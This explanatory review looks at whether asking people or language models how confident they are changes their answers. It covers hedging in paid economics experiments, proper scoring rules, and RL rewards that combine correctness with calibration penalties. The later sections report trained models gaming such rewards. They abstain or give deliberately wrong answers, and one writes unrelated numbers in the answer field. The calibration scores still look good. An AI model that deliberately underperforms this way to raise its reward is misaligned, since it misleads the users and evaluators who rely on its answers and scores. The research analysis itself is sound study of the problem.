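# Does asking a language model how confident it is change what it does?

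## What a confidence question is and how it could change the task

Confidence elicitation means asking a person or a model to state how likely its answer is to be correct. Psychologists collect these ratings to study how well people monitor their own thinking. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect them because a rating can help someone decide whether to trust an answer, check it or send the question elsewhere. Both groups usually assume that asking for a rating does not change how the person or model does the task. If it does, researchers are measuring behaviour that is partly a result of their own question.

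### Four ways of asking

A researcher can ask a language model a factual question, such as what year the Suez Canal opened (1869), in at least four ways.

- The prompt asks for the year and nothing else. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used an answer-only instruction of this kind, which requests a best guess in as few words as possible.
- The prompt asks for a probability of success first and the year afterwards. The training method that Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, propose has the model write a probability, then its reasoning, then its answer, and finally a second probability.
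- The prompt asks for both at once, with the year first. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, wrote a widely reused template for this, which requests "your best guess and the probability that it is correct".
- The model answers the bare question, and only then does a new message ask about confidence. The follow-up in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks for a figure from 0% to 100%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) the follow-up is a separate prompt that shows the model the question and its earlier answer, and offers ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

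These prompts differ in what text stands in front of the answer, and for most language models that decides what can influence it. A standard model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a text of L tokens the probability

P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}),

so each token depends on the tokens to its left and on nothing to its right. As Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models*, explain, a token joins the context for everything that follows as soon as the model emits it, and the model never revisits it. The exceptions are diffusion language models, which start from a corrupted text and refine all positions together over several passes.

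If the confidence question comes in a new message after the model has answered the Suez question, it cannot have changed that answer, because the text before "1869" is the same as in the answer-only prompt. It can still lead the model to write a second, different answer. This holds only for one question in a fresh conversation. If the researcher then asks about the Panama Canal in the same chat, the earlier confidence question is part of the context, and the next answer may well depend on it.

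A confidence request in the original prompt could affect the answer even if the score comes last, because every token of the answer depends on a prompt that contains words such as "probability" and "correct". The model may also prepare for text that it has yet to write. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet. Before starting the second line, the model already represented a candidate rhyme, "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed that concept, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This suggests that a model producing one word at a time can still be influenced by what it has to write later, though the experiment does not show that a coming confidence score shapes an answer.

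When a model gives its probability before its answer, the number itself may also influence the answer. For example, a model that has just written "0.4" generates its answer with that 40% estimate already in its context.

Whether the request comes before or after the answer also changes what the number measures. Finlay and colleagues write the two quantities as P(correct | question) and P(correct | question, reasoning, answer). Suppose a model gets the Suez date right in six attempts out of ten. Before it answers, its confidence should be 0.6. After it answers, a well-informed score would be close to 1 for "1869" and close to 0 for "1859". Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, borrows two terms from memory research, calling the estimate before the answer a "feeling of knowing" and the one after it a "judgement of learning". The second term fits loosely,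 because in psychology a judgement of learning is a forecast of later recall. In tests on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kale found the later estimate more accurate in nearly all settings, though generally by a modest margin. Because the two numbers measure different things, a difference between them is not evidence that asking changed what the model does.

### Two kinds of confidence score

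Verbalized confidence is the level of confidence that a model writes out, as a number or a phrase. Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the answer it chose. A researcher with access to that distribution can read this probability without asking the model how confident it is. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate it for multiple-choice questions by rescaling the scores for the option tokens to sum to one and taking the selected option's value. When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities have to be combined. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, so if "1869" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

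The evidence suggests that the written number does not simply report the token probability. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on eight classification tasks and found an average question-by-question correlation of only 0.135. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the model's internal state just before the answer, where it directly produces the first answer token. Interventions there did not drive the confidence that the model later stated. The signal that did drive it appeared only after the answer. An experiment that finds a change in one kind of score has therefore not shown a change in the other.

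### Calibration and scoring rules

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, calculate the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

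Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 0.9 on five of them and gets four right, an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1. It states 0.6 on the other five and gets two right, an accuracy of 0.4 and a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so

ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

Now suppose the model states 0.6 on all ten answers. Six of the ten are correct, so its ECE is zero, but its scores no longer help identify the wrong answers. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case and therefore report AUROC, a ranking measure, alongside ECE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.71 for the first set of scores and 0.5 for the second, which is no better than chance.

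A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for the probabilities they state, and their expected reward is highest when they report their true beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write this condition as S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), where Q is the forecaster's true belief, P is any other report, and S(P, Q) is the reward the forecaster expects from reporting P. The rule is strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the maximum.

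The quadratic rule, or Brier score, is the best-known example. In work on language models it is usually written as a penalty, (p − c)², where p is the stated probability and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (Gneiting and Raftery sum over both outcomes and reverse the sign, which doubles the size of the figure but doesn't change how forecasts rank.) A model that states 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Reporting your true belief gives the lowest expected penalty. If your true belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 and reporting complete certainty gives 0.30. In the ten-question example, the varied scores have an average penalty of 0.225 and the constant 0.6 has 0.24, so the Brier score ranks the informative model higher, whereas ECE ranked the uninformative one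 higher.

The logarithmic rule scores a report by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. A stated confidence of 0.8 scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the answer is right and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it is wrong. The rule penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier rule does. A wrong answer stated with 0.99 confidence scores −4.61, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

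Some reasonable-looking rewards lack this property. Suppose the reward is the probability that the person assigned to the outcome that occurs. Someone who believes an event has a 0.7 chance of happening and reports r expects a reward of 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r). This is highest at r = 1, so the best report is a false claim of certainty.

A proper scoring rule gives a person or model reason to report confidence honestly when the answer is already settled. This can fail when the same person or model is also rewarded for the answer, because there may then be a reason to hedge. A trained model answering a prompt normally receives no reward at all. The researcher calculates the Brier score afterwards, and it acts as an incentive only if someone used it in training.

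### Reactivity and the comparison that reveals it

Reactivity is a change in behaviour or performance caused by measuring it. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, call it positive when the measurement improves performance and negative when it impairs it. Good calibration cannot rule out reactivity, because calibration compares a confidence score with the answer given alongside it and does not show what the same person would have answered if they had not been asked how confident they were.

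Comparing the same task with and without the confidence question reveals reactivity. In one of their own experiments, Double and Birney had one group solve Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test made of visual patterns, and rate their confidence after every item, while a control group solved the same items without ratings. Each rating came after its answer, but from the second item onwards the participants remembered being asked and knew that another rating was coming. This puts them closer to a model whose prompt announces the request in advance than to a model asked in a follow-up message, which cannot affect the answer it has already given.

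The comparison looks easier with models, since a researcher can delete a sentence from a prompt and run it again, but in practice the prompts tend to differ in several ways at once. Kim and Kang put the same questions to five models under their answer-only instruction and under the template from Tian and colleagues, and the text of the two answers differed on 59.5% of questions. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling does not explain the differences. But some answers may differ only in wording, and the template adds labels and an example layout as well as the request for a probability, so the 59.5% is not an estimate of the request's effect.

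The same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the request by keeping each answer fixed and deleting only the words that ask for a probability. The average token-probability score was 0.732 with those words and 0.663 without them. Some of this difference may arise because the models produced the answers under the full prompt, and an answer tends to score higher in the context that generated it. When the reply opened with the label "Answer:" instead of "Guess:", the same deletion changed the average by only 0.004.

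### Four outcomes that can move separately

A confidence question could change many of a model's answers without changing its average accuracy, the outcome most people have in mind when they ask whether the question "does anything". Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right both with and without the confidence request. The request may have had no effect, or it may have turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, changing a fifth of the answers. Which answers change is therefore a separate outcome, which researchers can see only by comparing the two runs question by question.

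A confidence question can also change how willing a model is to answer. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know", and coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions and gets 60 right, or 75% of those it tried. If a confidence question leads it to answer only 60, with 51 right, its accuracy on attempted questions rises to 85%, but it gives nine fewer correct answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

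A model's willingness to answer a problem by itself can be only loosely tied to its ability to solve it. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into reasoning that a model had already begun, then recorded whether the model answered by itself or delegated the problem to a tool. Across 18 combinations of open-weight model and task, delegation rates under the two sentences differed by a median of 20.6 percentage points, but the problems where the model's behaviour changed were only weakly related to those it would have failed unaided. An inserted sentence is a stronger intervention than a question, so the size of this effect does not carry over to asking a model how confident it is.

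Finally, the reported confidence can change while the answers stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that attitude cues before the task, such as approval or criticism, could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token probabilities. The form of the request also matters. When Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, expected calibration error was 0.068 when the model gave the answer and probability together and 0.131 when it gave the probability in a second round. The difference could come from a change in the scores or in the answers, because only the first prompt told the model before it answered that it would have to give a probability.

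A confidence question might produce such changes in several ways. When pay or training reward depends on both an answer and a stated probability, a person or model can use one to hedge against a poor result on the other. In a game, having to predict what another player will do may change how a person thinks about their own move. For a model, the question is also extra text, which can alter an answer regardless of its content. It may shift the model's activations (the internal values from which it computes the next token) or move the threshold at which it declines to answer. Even a question asked after the first answer may cause the model to revise it.

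## Hedging when people are paid for both choices and predictions

Belief elicitation means asking a participant to state the probability of an event, such as another player's move. Economists do this because a choice alone is often hard to interpret. Someone who refuses to cooperate in a game may expect the other player to exploit her, or she may expect cooperation and want to take advantage of it. Economists usually pay for accurate answers, as they do for most decisions in their experiments. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, cite evidence that payment makes stated beliefs less noisy.

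The participant normally earns money from the game as well as from her predictions, so she may care about the risk to her total earnings and not about each payment separately. She may then state a belief that reduces this risk instead of the one she holds.

### How a prediction can insure a choice

Suppose a player has made her move and will earn 10 if the other player picks A, and nothing if he picks B. She earns another 10 if she correctly predicts his pick. If she predicts A, she earns either 20 or 0. If she predicts B, she receives exactly one of the two payments, so she earns 10 for certain.

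Let p be the probability she gives to A. Predicting A earns 20p on average, which is more than 10 whenever p is above one half. A player who cared only about average earnings would therefore predict whichever pick she thought more likely. But many people are risk averse and will give up some average earnings for certainty. Economists represent this with a utility function in which each extra unit of money adds less value than the one before, such as the square root. Predicting B then has a utility of √10 ≈ 3.16 and predicting A has an expected utility of p√20 ≈ 4.47p. The certain 10 is better whenever

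p√20 < √10, that is, p < 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

A player who thinks there is a 60% chance that the other player will pick A will therefore predict B. A researcher who takes the prediction at face value will conclude that she expected B, and may wonder why she made a move that pays only if he picks A.

Hedging can also distort the choice. Blanco and colleagues give the example of a player who decides whether to trust someone with money. She may trust him when she is only moderately optimistic, because a pessimistic prediction will pay out if he keeps the money. A proper scoring rule does not solve this, since it makes an honest prediction the best one only for someone who maximizes average earnings.

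### Paying for one task at random

Blanco and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which is to let a fair random draw decide whether the game or the prediction pays. In the example, a player who predicts A now wins 10 with probability p whichever task the draw selects. If she predicts B, she wins with probability p when the game pays and 1 − p when the prediction pays, so her overall chance is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

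Predicting A is better whenever p exceeds one half. Her attitude to risk no longer matters, because both predictions pay either 10 or nothing and she only has to pick the one more likely to pay. Each task now pays only half the time, so the experimenter can double the amounts to keep the average incentives the same.

*Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) gives the general theory. In a set of slides, Healy illustrates the problem with two choices, first between a left shoe and an apple, then between a right shoe and a banana. Someone who will receive both picks may take the two shoes, even if she would rather have a piece of fruit than a single shoe. If she will receive only one pick, she has no reason to take a shoe.

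This works if people satisfy statewise monotonicity, where a "state" is one possible result of the payment draw. Under this condition, if a change gives a person something she prefers under one result and leaves the others the same, she must prefer the whole package with that change. For the player with p above one half, switching her prediction from B to A improves her prospects if the draw selects the prediction and changes nothing if it selects the game, so she will predict A if she satisfies the condition.

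A player can violate it by disliking unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose she cannot settle on a value for p and thinks it could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. Predicting A could leave her with a chance as low as 0.3, while predicting B gives her exactly one half whatever p is. If she judges each option by its worst case, she predicts B. But if the prediction were her only task, she would predict A, because its worst case is 0.3 and B's is 0.2.

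Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, tested random payment directly with 1,003 people online. Participants first answered a series of questions under random payment. The researchers then told half of them that those answers would not count and that their pay would depend only on one more question, a repeat of an earlier one. Random payment changed the distribution of answers on two of the four questions the researchers checked, and the relationship between answers in five of the six possible pairs of questions.

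For example, one question offered $5 for certain or an 80% chance of $7, and another offered a 25% chance of $5 or a 20% chance of $7. Standard expected utility theory implies that a person who takes the $7 gamble in one should take it in the other. Under random payment, 59% of participants were consistent, but the estimate was 69% after correcting for the distortion. Distortion in pairs of answers matters a good deal for belief elicitation, because researchers usually collect beliefs to see how they relate to choices. However, this experiment used lottery choices and a task comparing numbers of dots, so it does not show how well random payment works for a game and a prediction. Earlier studies of random payment had mixed results, and Calford and Chakraborty note that most of them had smaller samples.

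### An obscure hedge and a prominent one

Blanco and colleagues compared the two ways of paying in two games. The first was a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The first mover can end the game with 10 for each player or cooperate. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover chooses between 14 each and taking 17 while leaving the first mover 7. Sixty students in London made a decision for each role and guessed how many of the nine others in their session had cooperated as second movers. They could earn up to 15 for the guess under a quadratic scoring rule. Thirty students were paid for both the game and the guess, and the other thirty were paid for one of the two, chosen at random.

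A student could hedge here by cooperating as first mover and guessing too low, so that the guess would pay more if cooperation turned out to be rare. Hedging should therefore have led to more cooperation when both tasks paid, or to lower guesses among those who cooperated. Blanco and colleagues found neither. When both tasks paid, 16 of the 30 students cooperated as first movers, and their average guess was 6.13. When only one task paid, 17 of the 30 cooperated, and their average guess was 6.18. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards. Eight of the 30 students paid for both tasks said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce risk, but they meant risk within the guessing task.

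The researchers designed the second game, which students in Copenhagen played, to make the hedge as obvious as they could. Two players each choose X or Y. If they choose the same letter, they earn nothing. If they choose different letters, the one who chose X earns 16 and the one who chose Y earns 14. Each player also predicts the opponent's choice on a ten-step scale from "strongly X" to "strongly Y", and a strong prediction earns 15 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. When players are paid for both tasks, someone who chooses X and strongly predicts X is sure to earn 15 or 16. Someone who chooses Y and strongly predicts X earns either 29 or nothing.

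When students were paid for both tasks, 13 of 40 (32.5%) chose a letter and strongly predicted that their opponent would choose the same one. Under random payment, 12 of 74 (16.2%) did so. The 16.2% is a baseline for people who choose this combination for other reasons, such as confusion or picking at random, so hedging may account for about half of the 32.5%. The samples were small, and a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty (p = 0.058 on one test and 0.048 on a more powerful one).

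The students' written comments are stronger evidence. Fifteen of the 40 explained the hedge without being asked, and 11 of those 15 used it. Only two of the 74 students under random payment described a chance to hedge, and neither made a hedging choice.

Some students who understood the hedge turned it down. A few preferred to gamble. Others expected most people to take the obvious hedge and choose X, so they chose Y and predicted X. They reported what they believed and played the best response to it, but they held that belief because of how the experiment paid. In this game, hedgers mostly choose X and the people who anticipate them choose Y, so the two reactions partly cancel out, and a researcher who looked only at how often people chose each letter could miss both.

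Random payment did not remove every hedge-like choice. Four students understood the procedure but still chose a combination that would make them right in exactly one task, because they wanted a guaranteed 50% chance of winning. Ambiguity aversion would lead to this choice, but the researchers did not measure it separately.

### Stakes and outside bets

People can have reason to misreport a belief even when they aren't playing a game, if they stand to gain or lose from the event itself. Armantier and Treich (2010) examined this in *Eliciting Beliefs*, a working paper that the *European Economic Review* published in 2013. They tested 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where they could offer large rewards. The highest was slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. For each of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, participants chose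 from a table of payments based on a quadratic scoring rule, and each choice corresponded to a stated probability. The true probabilities were known and ranged from 3% to 90%, so the researchers could measure the distortion directly.

With no other money at stake, participants overstated low probabilities and understated high ones, as risk-averse people should under this rule. Multiplying the payments by ten increased the distortion. When the payments were hypothetical, reports were closer to the truth on average but noisier. Experimenters often keep payments for beliefs small, hoping to limit such problems. Armantier and Treich show that, in theory, smaller payments can either reduce or increase the bias, depending on how a person's risk aversion changes with the amount at stake.

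Some participants received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 CFA francs if the event occurred, while the scoring rule paid at most 4,000. They reported lower probabilities for likely events, and the larger bonus had a larger effect. Under a scoring rule, reporting a lower probability pays more if the event does not happen and less if it does. This helps someone who would otherwise miss out on the bonus and have more use for the extra money.

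Other participants received 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it on the event, which brings in a second decision and a true opportunity to hedge. The theory here has a surprising result: over a range of beliefs, the best report does not depend on the belief at all. Let k be the profit on each franc bet if the event occurs, and let m₁ and m₀ be the value to the person of an extra franc if it does or does not occur. If she bets part of her money but not all of it, she will have adjusted the bet until one more franc would gain as much in expected value as it would lose:

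p k m₁ = (1 − p) m₀.

Under the quadratic rule, raising the reported probability q slightly gains an amount proportional to 1 − q if the event occurs and loses an amount proportional to q if it doesn't. The best report therefore satisfies

p (1 − q) m₁ = (1 − p) q m₀.

Substituting the first condition into the second gives 1 − q = kq, so

q = 1/(1 + k).

Her best report does not depend on her true belief p. It is 50% if a winning bet doubles her money (k = 1) and 25% if it quadruples her money (k = 3).

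Participants moved in this direction, but not nearly as far. They tended to bet more on likely events and to report lower probabilities for them than participants who had no bet did. Their reports still rose with the true probability. When a winning bet quadrupled the money, participants overstated probabilities up to a crossover point slightly above 40% and understated higher ones. In theory, the crossover should have been at 25%.

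### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

Economists have designed scoring rules that should elicit honest predictions even from risk-averse people. One of them, the binarized scoring rule, pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. The only outcomes are winning and not winning, so a person who wants the prize should maximize her chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule with students in Pittsburgh. They told each student the probability that the computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and asked the student to report how likely red was. A student who reported q would win $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue.

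Suppose a student knows that the urn has an 80% chance of being red. If she reports 0.8, she wins with probability 0.96 if the urn is red and 0.36 if it is blue, so her overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84. If she reports 0.7 instead, those probabilities become 0.91 and 0.51, and her overall chance is 0.83. Losing five percentage points if the urn is red to gain fifteen if it is blue may look like a good trade, and it lowers her overall chance by only one point.

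The instructions for every group stated that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. One group of students also saw the chances of winning for each possible report, another saw them and had a calculator that combined the two chances into one, and a third saw no figures.

| What students saw | False reports, all probabilities | False reports when the true probability was not 50% | Reports shifted towards 50% when the true probability was not 50% |
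|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

In another group, students learned the figures gradually through feedback after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also showed students the same pairs of chances without asking for a belief, and a large majority failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. This suggests that the payments themselves caused errors, and that students had not simply misunderstood the question. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre, though a reanalysis cannot show whether new participants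 would behave the same way.

Some of these students seem to have treated a single report as insurance against the less likely colour. Several wrote that reporting 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. They had no separate choice to insure, so they were not hedging between an action and a report.

This kind of bias can change a study's conclusion. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition without showing the payment figures, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why more men entered a tournament. When they showed the figures, the gender gap in stated confidence disappeared, though men still competed more.

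Some researchers have therefore asked whether it is worth paying for beliefs at all. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, as summarized in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, compared elaborate payment rules with simple unpaid questions and found that the rules did not always produce better data. In *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019) offered a reward for roughly correct answers to a random group of the 3,696 people in a German survey. The reward did not make beliefs about average earnings more accurate, but it improved answers about school spending, which are easier to find online. Encouraging people to use a search engine, with no reward for accuracy, had a very similar effect. The payment therefore probably changed what people knew when they answered, rather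 than how honestly they reported it.

### When people hedge in practice

People in these experiments hedged when they could easily see that one answer would cover a loss on the other, but they seldom looked for such opportunities. Blanco and colleagues found no clear sign of hedging in their own prisoner's dilemma, and they cite three earlier studies that explored hedging and had the same result. In one, people trading in an experimental asset market predicted prices about as accurately as observers who did not trade and were paid only for accuracy.

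It is unclear how much of this is due to visibility alone. The hedge was easier to see in the Copenhagen game than in the prisoner's dilemma, but it also removed more risk, and players predicted the choice of their own opponent instead of the choices of nine other people. Another treatment suggests that the layout of the options itself matters. When the researchers added a safe option to the prediction task, hedging almost disappeared and many students took the safe option, even though the hedge was still available and better for a typical risk-averse person. The students may have stopped looking for ways to avoid risk once they found an easy one.

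People can also hedge without it showing in their choices. When students predicted just X or Y, without the ten-step scale, their choices were almost the same whether both tasks paid or only one. Yet in the sessions where both paid, students again explained in their comments how they had hedged. Blanco and colleagues therefore recommend asking participants afterwards how they arrived at their answers. They also suggest telling participants why hedging will not help them under random payment, and asking for predictions about a whole group instead of one opponent, which weakens the link between the two payments.

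These precautions are harder to apply outside the laboratory. A person who forecasts the stock market or the future of her own industry may have savings or a job that depends on the outcome. Armantier and Treich point out that such stakes are often much larger than any reward for the forecast, and that researchers usually cannot observe them and so cannot correct for them.

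## Hedging when models are trained on both answers and stated confidence

A real incentive to hedge can arise only in training, because a model receives no reward from a chat prompt, even one that offers points. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and the model's weights are updated to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. If the score depends on both the answer and the stated confidence, training may favour a response that scores well overall but doesn't contain the model's best answer.

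### When a wrong answer earns more

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the trainer then subtracts a Brier penalty of k(q − c)². Here q is the stated confidence, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k is the weight of the penalty. Let p be the chance that the answer is correct. Because the Brier rule is proper, the best confidence to state for any given answer is q = p. The penalty is then k(1 − p)² with probability p and kp² with probability 1 − p, which averages kp(1 − p), so the average reward is

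p − kp(1 − p).

With k = 1 this equals p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always earns more on average. With k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. For example, an answer with p = 0.4 earns 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, because it gets no bonus and no penalty. For any k above 1, the deliberately wrong answer earns more on average when p is below 1 − 1/k.

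A logarithmic penalty with a weight of 1 has the same flaw. The average reward for honest confidence is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is about −0.19 at p = 0.5. The wrong answer again earns 0, which is more than honest confidence earns for any p below about 0.65.

Hedging this way requires an answer that the model knows is wrong. On an open question, the model can write nonsense, or "Unknown" if the grader counts that as an error. On a multiple-choice question, there may be no option that it knows is wrong. If it has no idea which of four options is right, each has a 25% chance, and it can be sure of being wrong only by giving an invalid answer.

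The wrong answer has the higher average reward, so unlike the hedges in the economic experiments, this one does not depend on a dislike of risk. The stated confidence is accurate because the answer has no chance of being right, so a researcher who looked only at calibration would see a perfect score and miss that the answer had become worse.

Training can produce this behaviour without the model planning it. Suppose k = 2 and a model writes ten responses to a question. Five are attempts with a stated confidence of 0.4, of which two are right and three wrong, and five say "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The right attempts score 0.28 each, the wrong ones −0.32, and the "Unknown" responses 0. Many training methods compare each response with the group average, here −0.04. The right attempts are well above it, so training encourages them. But if the model can't tell which attempts will succeed,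 the overall effect on attempts depends on their average score of −0.08, which is below the group average. "Unknown" scores above the group average, so it becomes more common.

### A joint reward that favours the best answer

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed the joint reward with k = 1, which they call RLCR ("reinforcement learning with calibration rewards"). They proved that for any answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. When confidence is stated this way, the answer most likely to be right earns the highest average reward.

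The second part depends on the size of the penalty. At any stated confidence p, right and wrong answers get different penalties, and the bonus for being right must be at least as large as the difference. For the Brier penalty, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic penalty, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

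With the Brier bonus, a right answer never earns less than a wrong one, but the two can tie. A right answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out this overlap and tests both a penalty weight reduced to 1/3 and a reward that always places right answers above wrong ones. The joint reward also rewards improvement on very hard questions only slightly. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to p², while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.1 in both cases.

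Damani and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training examples so that the models would often have reason to be unsure. They compared the joint reward with a reward for correctness alone.

| Model and task | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, joint reward | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, joint reward |
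|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Calibration improved in every case, and accuracy was lower by less than one percentage point. The HotpotQA test had 1,000 questions, so a gap of 0.9 points amounts to nine questions, which could easily be due to chance. On tasks outside the training data, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate with the joint reward after training on HotpotQA (56.2% against 53.9%) and less accurate after training on mathematics (50.9% against 52.5%).

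The two versions also had different prompts. Only the joint-reward model was told to analyse its uncertainty and state its confidence, so the comparison mixes the effects of the reward and the prompt. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-trained Qwen2.5-7B the longer instructions on HotpotQA, it scored 62.3%, so the reward can explain very little of the gap.

The researchers read the responses of one of their models and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, so it appeared to be giving wrong answers on purpose. This model had a short round of supervised training before it was trained with the joint reward on mathematics, and its accuracy on other tasks was only 43.8%. A one-line warning against putting arbitrary numbers in the answer field raised accuracy to 49.8%, so a formatting habit from the mathematics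 training caused much of the problem.

### Hedging in trained models

Damani and colleagues also tested rewards that should, in theory, encourage hedging. In a toy task, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt said that it could answer "−1" with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give that answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With the Brier penalty, it kept making real predictions and got 34.4% right. The prompt had suggested the "−1" answer, however, and when the researchers used the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA, the model still scored 59.5% and showed no sign of hedging.

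In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found hedging on ordinary question sets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random and reported the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
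| Correctness and Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

These results are close to what the derivation predicts. The Brier penalty did almost no harm at a weight of 1. At a weight of 2, it cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where p is more often below the break-even point. The logarithmic penalty has a higher break-even point and did more damage.

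In the last training step with the double Brier penalty, all eight responses to one question named the same company, with confidence between 60 and 70 out of 100. For another question, six of the eight responses said "Unknown" or something similar with a confidence of 0, while the other two gave an answer with confidences of 60 and 70. Tan and colleagues chose these examples by hand, but they also used a separate model to count how often two further models abstained across the test set. On hard questions, Qwen3-4B abstained 6% of the time after training on correctness alone and 53% with the double Brier penalty. For Gemma 4 E2B, the figures were 0.3% and 67%.

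The incentive did not always have this effect. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the double Brier penalty barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, even on hard problems that it got right only a third of the time. On DeepMath, another such set, the same penalty reduced its accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. Early in training, when it was seldom right, the model may have learned to give up and then had no successful attempts to learn from. Qwen3-4B did not hedge on DeepMath, and Gemma's accuracy did not fall under the logarithmic penalty.

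Hedging has therefore occurred in trained models, at least in small ones whose reward favoured it. It is less clear whether any of it was deliberate. The wrong answers were mostly abstentions, which the untrained models already produced on many hard questions, and training could have made them more common because they scored well. Tan and colleagues did not test whether a model that wrote "Unknown" could have given an answer more likely to be right instead. Some users would prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 40% chance of being right, although it counts as a loss of ability on a benchmark that measures correct answers.

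### Costs to accuracy without hedging

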